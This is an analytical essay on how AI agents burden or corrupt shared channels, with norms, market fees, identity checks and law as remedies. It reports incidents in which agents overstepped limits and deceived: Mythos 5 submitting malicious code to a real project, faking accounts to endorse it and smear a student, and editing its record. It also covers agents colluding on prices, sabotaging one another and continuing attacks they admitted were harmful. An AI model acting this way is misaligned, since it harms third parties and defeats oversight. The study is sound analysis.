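In the opening example, the detector flags 1.94% of the reviews, and the formula correctly gives 1%, even though half the flags are wrong. But the estimate is correct only if we use the right error rates. If the detector really flags 1.5% of genuine reviews and we assume it flags 1%, the estimate is about 1.5% instead of 1%.

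Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction to estimate how much of the text on the web is AI-written. They estimated the false-alarm rates from pages that Common Crawl had collected before 2022, when there was very little AI text. A free version of Pangram flagged a noticeable share of those pages. Pangram made fewer false alarms than a second detector, Binoculars, on government and university sites, but more on .com sites. Binoculars caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English, so they used it only for English. The correction could still be wrong if people now write more like chatbots than they did before 2022, though the model allows for some change in the error rates.

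By the reader-based test, damage depends on readers' decisions, so it isn't quite the same as the share of AI text, or even of fake entries. The most direct way to measure damage is to ask questions with known answers. A review site could buy a random sample of products and check whether the highly rated ones are better, and a search company could ask its system the same factual questions every month.

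Such tests need to be large to catch a gradual decline. If a search system answers 90% of questions correctly, a company that wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 88% needs about 3,800 new questions each time. It also needs to keep the questions secret, since publishers could otherwise correct only the few pages that the test depends on.

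## What agents owe the other users of a channel

Detectors usually find damage only after it occurs, but the people who build or run an agent can prevent it by keeping the agent from sending the harmful message.

Whether software can have duties of its own is a separate dispute. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses words like "plan" and "collude" for patterns of behaviour, without implying that an agent has intent or moral agency. Similarly, "the agent should refrain" can mean only that the people responsible for the agent should make it refrain.

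### The case for restraint

The argument has four premises:

- Other people's systems rely on the channel.
- The agent's action would make the channel worse for them.
- They haven't agreed to this, and nobody compensates them.
- The agent could reach its goal another way at a reasonable cost.

If we also accept that it is wrong to impose easily avoidable losses on others, then the agent should refrain.

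The assistant that reserves every table in town meets all four conditions. Restaurants and other diners rely on the booking systems, which now show false demand. A deposit may partly compensate a restaurant, but not a diner who goes elsewhere because the system wrongly lists it as full. The assistant could hold one table while its user decides, which would leave the user with slightly less choice.

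Competition also harms rivals without their consent, but it isn't a counterexample, because an honest price cut leaves the channel as accurate as before.

Agents can use an accurate channel to do wrong. In a pricing experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private way to communicate, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Every listing was true, so the agents did not make the board less accurate, and the objection to their conduct has to be that customers paid too much.

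Traders know that orders can be cancelled, and they accept the risk that a genuine order will disappear. They don't thereby consent to orders meant only to mislead them, though a spoofer might claim that they do. Players of a game can consent to being deceived, but their consent doesn't extend to anyone else. Zvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, makes an exception to a personal rule against lying for the board game Diplomacy, in which players expect to deceive each other.

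### Does one agent make a difference?

One more message may seem too small to matter. Whether that is true depends on how busy the channel is. Take the reviewer from the earlier queueing example, who handles μ = 10 reports a day while λ arrive. An extra report waits 1/(μ − λ) days on average, and it also delays the reports behind it until the queue next empties. The average number of reports in the system is λ/(μ − λ), and its derivative with respect to λ is μ/(μ − λ)². That is the total delay an extra report causes, and subtracting the report's own wait leaves the delay to everyone else:

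D = λ/(μ − λ)² days

| Reports arriving each day | Wait for the extra report | Total delay to other reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 hours | 18 minutes |
| 8 | 12 hours | 2 days |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 38 days |

The objection is right when the reviewer has plenty of spare time, because one extra report then hardly matters. It is badly wrong when the reviewer is near capacity, and the sender cannot tell from its own two-day wait that its report has added 38 days of waiting for others.

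A fake review may have no effect. If a site rounds ratings to a tenth of a star, most single reviews don't change the displayed rating. The agent can't know in advance which fakes will change it, but if one in 50 does, and the change costs shoppers £500 in total, each fake costs them £10 on average.

Imperceptible harms can add up. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each increase the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but who together leave the victims in agony.

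An AI agent may also affect a channel more than it appears to, because its copies are likely to do the same thing. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents adopted the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once. People who ask "what if everyone did that?" are usually imagining something unlikely, but an agent with thousands of copies can reasonably expect it to happen.

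### The user's interests

Working for a user doesn't free an agent from obligations to strangers, because users can't authorise what they have no right to do themselves. A client can't authorise a lawyer to forge a document, for example, and a user who may not post invented reviews doesn't gain the right by delegating the job to software.

The user's interests still affect how much of a burden an agent can reasonably place on others. An assistant that detects a gas leak should report it even if the city's fault-reporting line is busy and a neighbour has probably called already. A duplicate might take up a minute of staff time, but people could die if nobody reports the leak.

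Marchal and colleagues discuss a harder conflict, in which a user wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat and a sympathetic answer might help spread it. They suggest that every agent should respect a fixed minimum of social obligations, and beyond that should add context but leave the user in control. This division seems sensible for shared channels too, because an agent's public posts affect people who never chose to deal with it, while what it tells its own user is largely that user's business.

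### When others show no restraint

The hardest objection to answer is that an agent's restraint may help only the agents that don't hold back. In the earlier example, a system gives each free slot to the next request. If nine agents send 30 requests a second and a tenth sends one, the tenth gets one slot in 271, instead of the one in ten it would get if all sent requests at the same rate. Its user could reasonably complain that it is giving up too much.

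I think this objection is stronger for volume than for deception. An agent that sends more requests to keep its fair share is mostly responding to the agents crowding it out, although it also adds to the load. A seller that answers a rival's fake reviews with its own fakes deceives shoppers, who did nothing to provoke it.

Training agents to resist exploitation can cause bad behaviour. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated vending business. Anthropic blamed training specific to business tasks and training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

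Agents that are sabotaging one another can sometimes agree to stop. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program in different languages. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another, but 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. These agents shared a model and could leave each other messages. Anonymous traders on an exchange can't negotiate like this, so they probably need someone else to enforce a limit.

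### Six norms

The argument supports some fairly concrete rules.

| Norm | Case | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Send no message whose purpose is to burden others | A burst of 20,000 orders would slow rival traders | Send only the orders it would send if rivals didn't have to process them |
| Invent no independent voices | A maintainer doubts the agent's code | Reply from the same account |
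| Disclose automated authorship where readers rely on human origin | A guest asks for help with a hotel review | State that software wrote it from the guest's notes |
| Limit volume to what the task needs | A user wants dinner tonight | Hold one table, and release it before booking another |
| Ask how the channel would fare if every copy did the same | Sixteen agents share two servers, which accept six and two jobs a round | Choose the larger server at random, three times out of four |
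| Correct one's own errors | The agent has posted 10,000 entries in the wrong unit | Fix them and publish a notice |

A market maker that withdraws outdated offers passes the test for trading messages because it would withdraw them even if no rival had to process the cancellations. If its honest updates become so frequent that others fall behind in processing them, the limit on volume applies instead.

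Invented identities do harm because readers treat agreement between independent sources as evidence. Suppose a reviewer is three times as likely to endorse good code as bad code. Three independent endorsements then multiply the odds that the code is good by 27. If one agent controls all three accounts, its endorsements should multiply the odds by three at most, and should leave the odds unchanged if the agent would have praised the code regardless.

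Disclosure disadvantages honest users, because Knight and colleagues found that people distrust AI-written reviews. The norm therefore applies only when readers care whether a human wrote something, such as a review that claims personal experience. Someone who checks a bus timetable has no reason to care who typed it. Marchal and colleagues also note that records of who made what could help with surveillance, but an agent can disclose that it is automated without identifying its user.

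The question about copies is misleading if an agent applies it to a single choice. If all 16 agents chose the larger server, they would overload it, and if they all chose the smaller one, the overload would be worse. An agent that ruled out both would have no server left to use. It has to apply the question to a policy instead. If each agent chooses the larger server with a probability of 75%, on average 12 agents go there and four go to the other, which matches the servers' capacities.

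Deleting an error often doesn't fully correct it, because other systems may already have copied the entry. After some of the truces in Anthropic's experiment, agents removed their malicious code, left written apologies, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. An explanation gives anyone who relied on the earlier material a chance to repair their own work.

### The fake accounts of July 2026

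An agent broke several of these norms during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, which had internet access and the developers' misuse filters turned off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total that targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35.

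In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes a second account "masquerading as another human user" to endorse the code.

Sinan Can Demir, a student, warned the maintainer that the code would install malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent used a separate account to try to discredit Demir. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless instead of correcting the record. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

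The discussion of a proposed code change is a shared channel. Maintainers and AI coding tools read it, and every system that installs the project depends on the maintainer's decision. The fake endorsement therefore gave false information to many people besides the maintainer. Fake identities can also outlast the run that created them. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

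Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. These runs all came from one challenge with unusual settings, so they are weak evidence of how often agents do such things in ordinary use.

This behavior has appeared in more than one model and more than one test. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model also created fake identities, and that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had put great effort into uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public index that supplies most Python software.

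In another case, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected code from an agent known as MJ Rathbun. Anthropic (2026) describes how the agent then published an article attacking the maintainer personally. The agent needed no fake accounts for this, but it wrote the article to pressure the maintainer into changing their mind, and anything on the open web can turn up in a search.

### What developers' rules require

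Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) is the "final authority" on how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude should basically never lie to or deceive anyone it interacts with. It also lists not deceiving third parties on a client's behalf among the standards of a good professional. That rules out fake endorsements, even when they would help the user. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, and that the others may not always behave as it describes. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5's actions went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

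The constitution also supports the norm about copies, since it says that copies of a model make highly correlated choices and that their mistakes compound. Its disclosure rule is weaker than the norm proposed here. Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but a maintainer who sees an ordinary-looking account may never think to ask.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a chain of command from OpenAI to developers to users. Its 2025 versions also included instructions for models to act within an agreed scope and control the side effects of their actions. The instructions on scope and side effects come closer to limiting how much an agent sends than a rule about honesty can.

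Marchal and colleagues propose three virtues for agents: truthfulness, humility about the limits of their knowledge, and a willingness to pursue accuracy and revise beliefs. These fit well with the norms on invented voices and correcting errors, but they don't limit how much an agent sends. A truthful agent could still have sent the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's job-queue experiment. The paper's most useful proposal for shared channels is to reduce an agent's reward in training if it reaches its goal by misleading a human or another agent, which would protect strangers as well as the agent's own users.

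#### Knowing the rule and following it

Written rules don't guarantee good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took a summary of the GitHub run from just before the agent submitted its code, added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the agent continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions.

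When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the agent's summary of its own work, the agent continued in only three of 25 samples. The explicit prohibition was therefore far more effective than evidence of harm, which suggests that agents need specific rules, such as a ban on creating second accounts. A failure rate of 12% is still high, though a prohibition in the user's instructions might have been more effective. Specific rules also cover only the misconduct that someone anticipated.

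Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked even when they would say, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, but this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

### Blame for strategies nobody intended

If a person creates fake accounts, we can usually assume they meant to deceive someone. Blame is harder to assign when an agent learns a harmful strategy by itself, as the simulated trader did when it learned to spoof because spoofing was profitable.

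The US Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures trading, defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before the trade takes place. A neighbouring clause, on disrupting the market's closing period, also covers "reckless disregard", but the spoofing clause doesn't. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission issued guidance that spoofing requires more than recklessness.

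Intent can be fairly easy to prove when a person designed the strategy. In 2015 the trader Michael Coscia became the first person criminally convicted under the ban on spoofing. The programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had wanted it to act like a decoy. When a program learns to spoof from its profits, prosecutors have no such request to use as evidence.

A firm's responsibility should depend on what it knew and did. If it discovers the pattern and keeps the program running, it is reasonable to treat the spoofing as intentional from then on. If it suspects the pattern but avoids checking, it is reckless. Recklessness isn't enough for the spoofing clause, but the Commission's broader rule against manipulative schemes does cover it. A firm that tested the program carefully and still didn't foresee the pattern deserves much less blame, though the traders it misled lost just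 as much money.

Checking an agent once before release may not count as careful testing. Kurshan and colleagues point out that banks' usual methods for validating models assume a fixed algorithm, but a learning agent can change after it passes the check.

#### Can the agent's own intent settle the matter?

Courts could instead look for something like intent in the program. One test would be to replay the market with the other traders changed to ignore waiting orders. If the suspect orders then earn nothing, and the program stops placing them after retraining, their function was to influence those traders. This would be a better test than looking for high cancellation rates, which honest market makers also have. It wouldn't require courts to decide whether software has a mind, but it would need care, because some honest orders also depend on other traders seeing them.

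An agent's stated reasons are poor evidence. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, citing, among other things, a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues note that real programmers use such files too. Across the models they studied, only 11–57% of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. One of them justified continuing by saying that its "peers" were doing it. If operators could escape blame whenever an agent had convinced itself that no real person was involved, developers would have less reason to train agents not to reach convenient conclusions.

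#### Responsibility for the July incident

It makes more sense to ask who could have foreseen the harm and easily prevented it. In the AISI case, Anthropic and AISI both bear some blame. Anthropic trained the model, and when it investigated its own incidents, it identified "recklessness" and a tendency to disregard evidence that the internet was real. AISI chose to allow internet access and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

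Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports two views of AISI's conduct. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw the same failure in this incident and others at AI companies, and said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

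AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, and explained that the need for such instructions had not previously been clear for models with alignment training. That excuse was plausible in July 2026, but it would be much weaker for anyone who read the institute's report and then ran a similar test without those instructions.

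## Limits, fees, identity checks and law

Norms restrain only the agents whose owners adopt them. Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, argue that voluntary restraint fails when agents repeatedly compete for a shared resource, because an organisation whose agents hold back soon loses out to those whose agents don't. They conclude that the shared system has to enforce limits. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that even well-aligned agents can produce unsafe results together when they share finite resources.

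In the earlier example, nine agents each send 30 requests a second and a tenth sends one, so the tenth gets one slot in 271. If the system ignored all but one request a second from each agent, the tenth would get one slot in ten. The other nine would lose only about a tenth of their slots, and the system would have 10 requests a second to consider instead of 271.

Some shared resources have lasted for centuries under rules like this. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, irrigation systems and mountain pastures that their users managed themselves. In the ones that lasted, users limited how much each person could take, monitored one another, and punished first offences lightly and later ones more severely. Graduated punishment also suits software, because an agent's first offence may be caused by a bug. Reid and colleagues suggest slowing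 agents down as total use rises and pausing the whole system if total use passes a limit. They would keep the thresholds secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

The farmers and fishers Ostrom studied mostly knew their neighbours and expected to stay. An agent can leave and return under another name, which makes it harder to monitor and punish.

### Fees on orders

A fee gives senders a reason to consider the burden they place on others. In *Throttling hyperactive robots*, Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017) compare it to a road toll, which is meant mainly to move drivers away from rush hour, not to raise money. Ideally, the fee would rise as the channel gets busier. In the earlier example of a reviewer who can handle ten reports a day, one extra report delays the others by a total of 18 minutes when one report arrives a day, and by 38 days when 9.5 do. If each day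 of delay to a report costs £10, the right fee is about 12p in the first case and £380 in the second.

Stock exchanges usually use a cruder fee, which they charge for orders above a certain number per trade. Economists have studied such fees in several countries and reached different conclusions.

| Market | What traders paid for | Effect on orders | Effect on trading conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
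| Italy, April 2012 | Orders beyond 100 per trade in a day | Average ratio fell to 10 or less | Fewer shares on offer, larger price moves after trades, spreads unchanged |
| Canada, April 2012 | Every message | Messages fell by 30% | Spreads rose by 9% |
| Oslo, September 2012 | Orders beyond 70 per trade in a month, with exemptions | Ratios fell | Little change |
| India, first fee | High ratios, counting all orders for derivatives | Ratio fell | Improved |
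| India, second fee | High ratios, counting only some algorithmic orders | No change | No change |

Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar stocks elsewhere in Europe, over two months on either side of the fee's introduction. The quantity on offer fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the best five prices. Prices also moved about 45% more over a run of trades. Removing false orders shouldn't make real trading harder, so Friederich and Payne conclude that much of the lost quantity was genuine. The results were similar when they included rival exchanges, so trading hadn't simply moved there.

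The fee was small. A firm that made 1,000 trades and sent 300,000 orders in a day would have owed one cent on each of the 200,000 orders beyond the first 100 per trade. That comes to €2,000, but the exchange capped the charge at €1,000. Only seven firms had been averaging more than 100 orders per trade. Friederich and Payne suspect that these firms cut their orders mainly because they feared harsher action by the regulator.

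The damage may not have lasted. *Curbing the growth of stock trading?*, which covers the Italian market from 2011 to 2013, found that the fee had no meaningful impact. A longer study period shows whether traders adapt, but it also includes more unrelated events that could hide an effect.

Canada's regulator began charging for messages as well as trades, at roughly 0.02 cents per message. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) explain in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* why even this small charge could widen spreads. If updates cost money, market makers update their offers less often and widen their spreads to protect themselves from sniping. Traders also didn't know in advance how much they would owe, which may have made them more cautious than the charge justified.

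After the fee, small investors paid no more for immediate trades but earned less on orders they left waiting in the book, while institutions did better on their immediate trades. A second Canadian study, *Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?*, found that trading became more expensive for small, uninformed trades and cheaper for large, informed ones. The fee may therefore have mostly helped professionals, although many people would expect it to protect ordinary investors from fast traders.

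Oslo's exchange designed its fee to spare useful orders by not counting those that stayed in the book for more than a second or improved on the best price. Quote stuffing relies on orders that disappear much faster than that, so the exemption shouldn't help a trader who floods the exchange. Jørgensen and colleagues found that trading conditions neither improved nor got worse, and they credit the exemptions with preventing a decline.

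The Indian evidence complicates this explanation. In *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas studied two fees on the same exchange. The first applied to everyone, and the exchange introduced it because orders were overloading its computers. The market improved, probably because traders stopped sending unproductive orders that had exposed others to losses. The second was a response to public concern about algorithmic trading. It exempted market makers and orders within 1% of the last price, so traders moved orders inside that range.

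So exemptions can protect useful orders, but they can also make a fee pointless. The results are most consistent with a fee helping where wasteful messages are a real problem and doing harm where market makers send most of the messages. This explanation is partly after the fact, since the countries also differed in many other ways. The studies measured general trading conditions, not bursts of orders, so they don't show whether the fees reduced quote stuffing.

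### Limits on submissions

Before language models, the effort of writing something limited how much people sent, as a fee would. Narayanan cites a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. When an AI tool made it easy to tailor a letter to a job, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 51%. Employers relied more on applicants' work history, which presumably made it harder for people without one to get started.

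Publishers have faced the same problem. In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped accepting submissions because of a flood of machine-written stories. Its editor, Neil Clarke, worried that new barriers would mainly hurt new authors and those in other countries. Later that year, Amazon limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new books a day. The limit restricts hardly any honest authors, because few people could write that fast, but it still allows one account to publish 1,095 books a year.

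Open-source projects have tried removing the reward for submissions. False reports were no longer a problem for curl after it stopped paying, though much of the improvement may be due to better models. Curl also closed to reports in July, which gave its maintainers a rest, but a project that stayed closed permanently would leave flaws undiscovered.

A deposit would discourage careless reports while costing careful researchers less than a fee would. Suppose an accepted report is worth $100 to its sender, and that a careful researcher is right 80% of the time while someone who sends unchecked AI output is right 5% of the time. The sender of unchecked output then expects to gain $5 per report.

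| Charge per report | Average cost to the careful researcher | Average cost to the careless sender |
|---|---|---|
| $6 fee | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| $6 deposit, returned if the report is right | $1.20 | $5.70 |

Both charges make careless reports unprofitable, but the deposit costs the careful researcher only a fifth as much. With a deposit, however, someone still has to judge each report, a sender may dispute the decision, and a student without a bank card may not be able to pay. A deposit also wouldn't prevent a flood of accurate reports. Most of the reports from Anthropic's scanner described real problems, so curl would have returned nearly all the deposits.

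Limits can also interfere with legitimate work. In a market simulation by Nandi and colleagues, order limits cut one model's legitimate trading by about 15%.

All these rules are easier to evade if one agent can open many accounts. A limit of three books a day becomes 300 for someone with 100 accounts.

### Proving who is behind an agent

#### Signed requests and agent IDs

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets agents sign their requests to websites. A site can then confirm which company's agent sent a request and apply a single limit to that company, however many internet addresses its agents use. This would help sites like Wikimedia's, where measures against the worst bots sometimes block well-behaved ones.

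A signature doesn't make an operator behave well. For signatures to have much effect, sites also have to give unsigned visitors less access, which affects students running small research programs as well as abusive crawlers.

An ID that works across many sites needs an issuer that they all trust. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards are mature but no such issuer exists. A company can vouch for its own agents, but nobody can vouch for an agent that someone runs on a home computer. The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, a free service that made encrypted website connections nearly universal by issuing certificates automatically. Nobody has the funding and authority to do the same for agents.

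Withdrawing an ID is difficult too. Without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell every site that an ID is no longer valid. IDs that expire quickly reduce the problem, but they don't suit agents that run for months.

Payment networks are further ahead in identifying agents. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and it lets the shop and the banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. This was probably easier because, unlike a discussion forum, a card network already has a central operator and banks that know who their customers are.

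#### Proof of personhood

An ID for each agent doesn't stop one person from running thousands of them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. If a site counts each agent as an independent voice, a few people can outvote everyone else.

*Proof of personhood* would give each human at most one basic credential and link all of that person's agents to it. A site could then count 88 endorsements from one person's agents as a single endorsement. In the July 2026 incident, such a system might have shown the maintainer that the same operator ran both the account that submitted the malicious code and the account that praised it.

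People usually prove they are human with an official document, a phone number or a bank card, but some people have none of these. Identity checks also threaten privacy, because a company that holds everyone's documents could connect a person's posts across many sites. A whistleblower or someone asking about an illness may have good reason to avoid this. Cryptography can reduce the danger by letting people prove one fact without revealing others. For example, a credential could show a site that its holder doesn't already have an account there, without revealing a name. It could use a different code on each site so that the accounts are harder to link. The issuer would still need to check once that each applicant was a real person and hadn't applied before.

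Even perfect identity checks would miss much of the current fraud. The reviewers whom Amazon sellers recruited on Facebook were real people who could have passed them. People could also sell or rent their credentials.

Sites that don't check identity have to be suspicious of all newcomers. Suppose a forum lets accounts post links only after 30 days of good behaviour. A banned spammer then has to wait 30 days before posting links from a new account, but so does every honest newcomer. The spammer can avoid most of the delay by opening 1,000 accounts on the same day and using them one at a time, which an ordinary newcomer has no reason to do. Identity checks would make the waiting period unnecessary for people who can pass them, so the choice is partly between reducing privacy and delaying newcomers.

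### Enforcing the rules on false orders

Spoofing cases usually depend on intent, which an order doesn't reveal. The Upper Tribunal's *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez & Ors v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) shows how a regulator can infer it from trading records. Three traders at Mizuho International in London placed large orders for Italian government bond futures while they had smaller orders on the opposite side. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial markets regulator, identified 233 occasions when they did this in June and July 2016 and compared their large orders with other people's.

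| Orders for at least 200 contracts | The three traders | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Traded at least partly | 1.5% | 72% |
| Placed at the best price or better | 1.9% | 80% |

By contrast, 95% of the small orders' volume traded before the traders cancelled the large ones. The traders said the large orders served legitimate strategies, such as gathering information about the market. The tribunal didn't believe them and ruled that all three had deliberately and dishonestly abused the market. It upheld their bans from the industry and set penalties of £223,400, £100,000 and £57,600.

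A regulator could use this method on an AI agent that had learned to spoof, because the method relies heavily on what the orders did. The same comparisons would show that the orders were misleading, but they might not show that any person intended this. The case also took nine years from the trading to the ruling, and an agent could change its strategy many times in that period.

Successful cases against high-frequency traders were rare at first. In 2014, Friederich and Payne knew of only three, against Trillium Brokerage Services and Michael Coscia's Panther Energy Trading in the United States and Swift Trade in Britain. All three concerned false signals rather than overload.

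The US ban on spoofing can in principle cover quote stuffing in futures markets. Guidance from 2013 gives examples of spoofing that include sending or cancelling orders to overload an exchange's quotation system or to delay other people's trades. The guidance excludes reckless trading, so prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

China avoids the question of intent by counting messages. Under rules in force since July 2025, its stock exchanges classify an account as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in one second or 20,000 in a day. These accounts can still trade, but they face extra reporting duties and closer supervision, and the exchanges can charge them more. The daily threshold is stricter for steady traders because it averages only about 1.4 messages a second over a four-hour trading day. A burst like those in Google's stock in August 2010, with 5,500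 cancellations a second, would be about 18 times the one-second threshold.

### Fake reviews and AI labels

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews took effect in October 2024. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) counts six banned practices and gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. The rule bans invented reviews, including those written by AI, and payments for reviews that express a particular opinion. A business that buys fake reviews breaks the rule if it knew or should have known they were fake. This standard suits AI agents better than the US ban on spoofing does, because a company can't avoid liability just by failing to check how its agent obtained the reviews.

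Whether a penalty deters anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. If one fake review in 10,000 led to the maximum penalty, the average cost would be $5.31 per fake, and a seller who gained $10 from each would still profit. The Commission does bring cases, such as its October 2026 action against a company it accused of defrauding customers with false promises of help and deceptive reviews. But sellers and reviewers in other countries are harder to reach.

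The European Union's AI Act regulates the origin of content rather than its accuracy. Article 50 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must disclose that deepfakes and certain texts about matters of public interest are AI-generated. They don't have to label a text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

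These duties took effect in stages. The labelling requirement dates from 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU*, 2026) and binds both providers and deployers (Constantin, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, 2026). But a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed some of the EU AI Act's requirements (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). Members of the European Parliament approved the changes in June, and the Act's main provisions remain (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

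BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December 2026 as the start of the duty to mark AI output. The later date probably applies to systems already on the market in August, because the Commission's original Omnibus proposal gave those systems extra time. If so, the duty now covers both old and new systems, but it is too recent for anyone to know how well companies comply.

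Marks could help developers who want to keep AI text out of their training data. They will probably help much less against fake reviews, which even a perfect AI-text detector couldn't reliably identify.

### Harms that the rules miss

None of these laws clearly covers a web page written to influence AI answers. Consumer law in many countries forbids false claims about a product, so it may apply to rewritten descriptions that contain invented numbers. It does little to restrict an accurate page worded to make a model more likely to use it. The US rule covers reviews and testimonials, not ordinary descriptions. The AI Act might require a mark on text written by a model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from publishing that text, and a person could write the same page by hand.

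Political material is even harder to regulate. A network that republishes state media for chatbots to find may be legal in many countries, and a ban on misleading articles would give governments considerable power over the press.

The law also mostly doesn't cover accurate messages that overload their readers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act can be used to punish someone who deliberately disables a website with a flood of requests, but it applies only to unauthorised acts. A project that publishes an address for vulnerability reports has invited people to use it. If 500 people each send an accurate report on the same day, they have probably broken no law, and the maintainers can rely only on their own rules.

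Without waiting for legislation, companies that run AI search can rank manipulative pages lower or limit how many results come from one publisher. They have a commercial reason to, since bad answers drive users away. But keeping ranking rules secret to prevent manipulation also makes it hard for honest publishers to find out why a page has disappeared from the answers or to challenge the decision.
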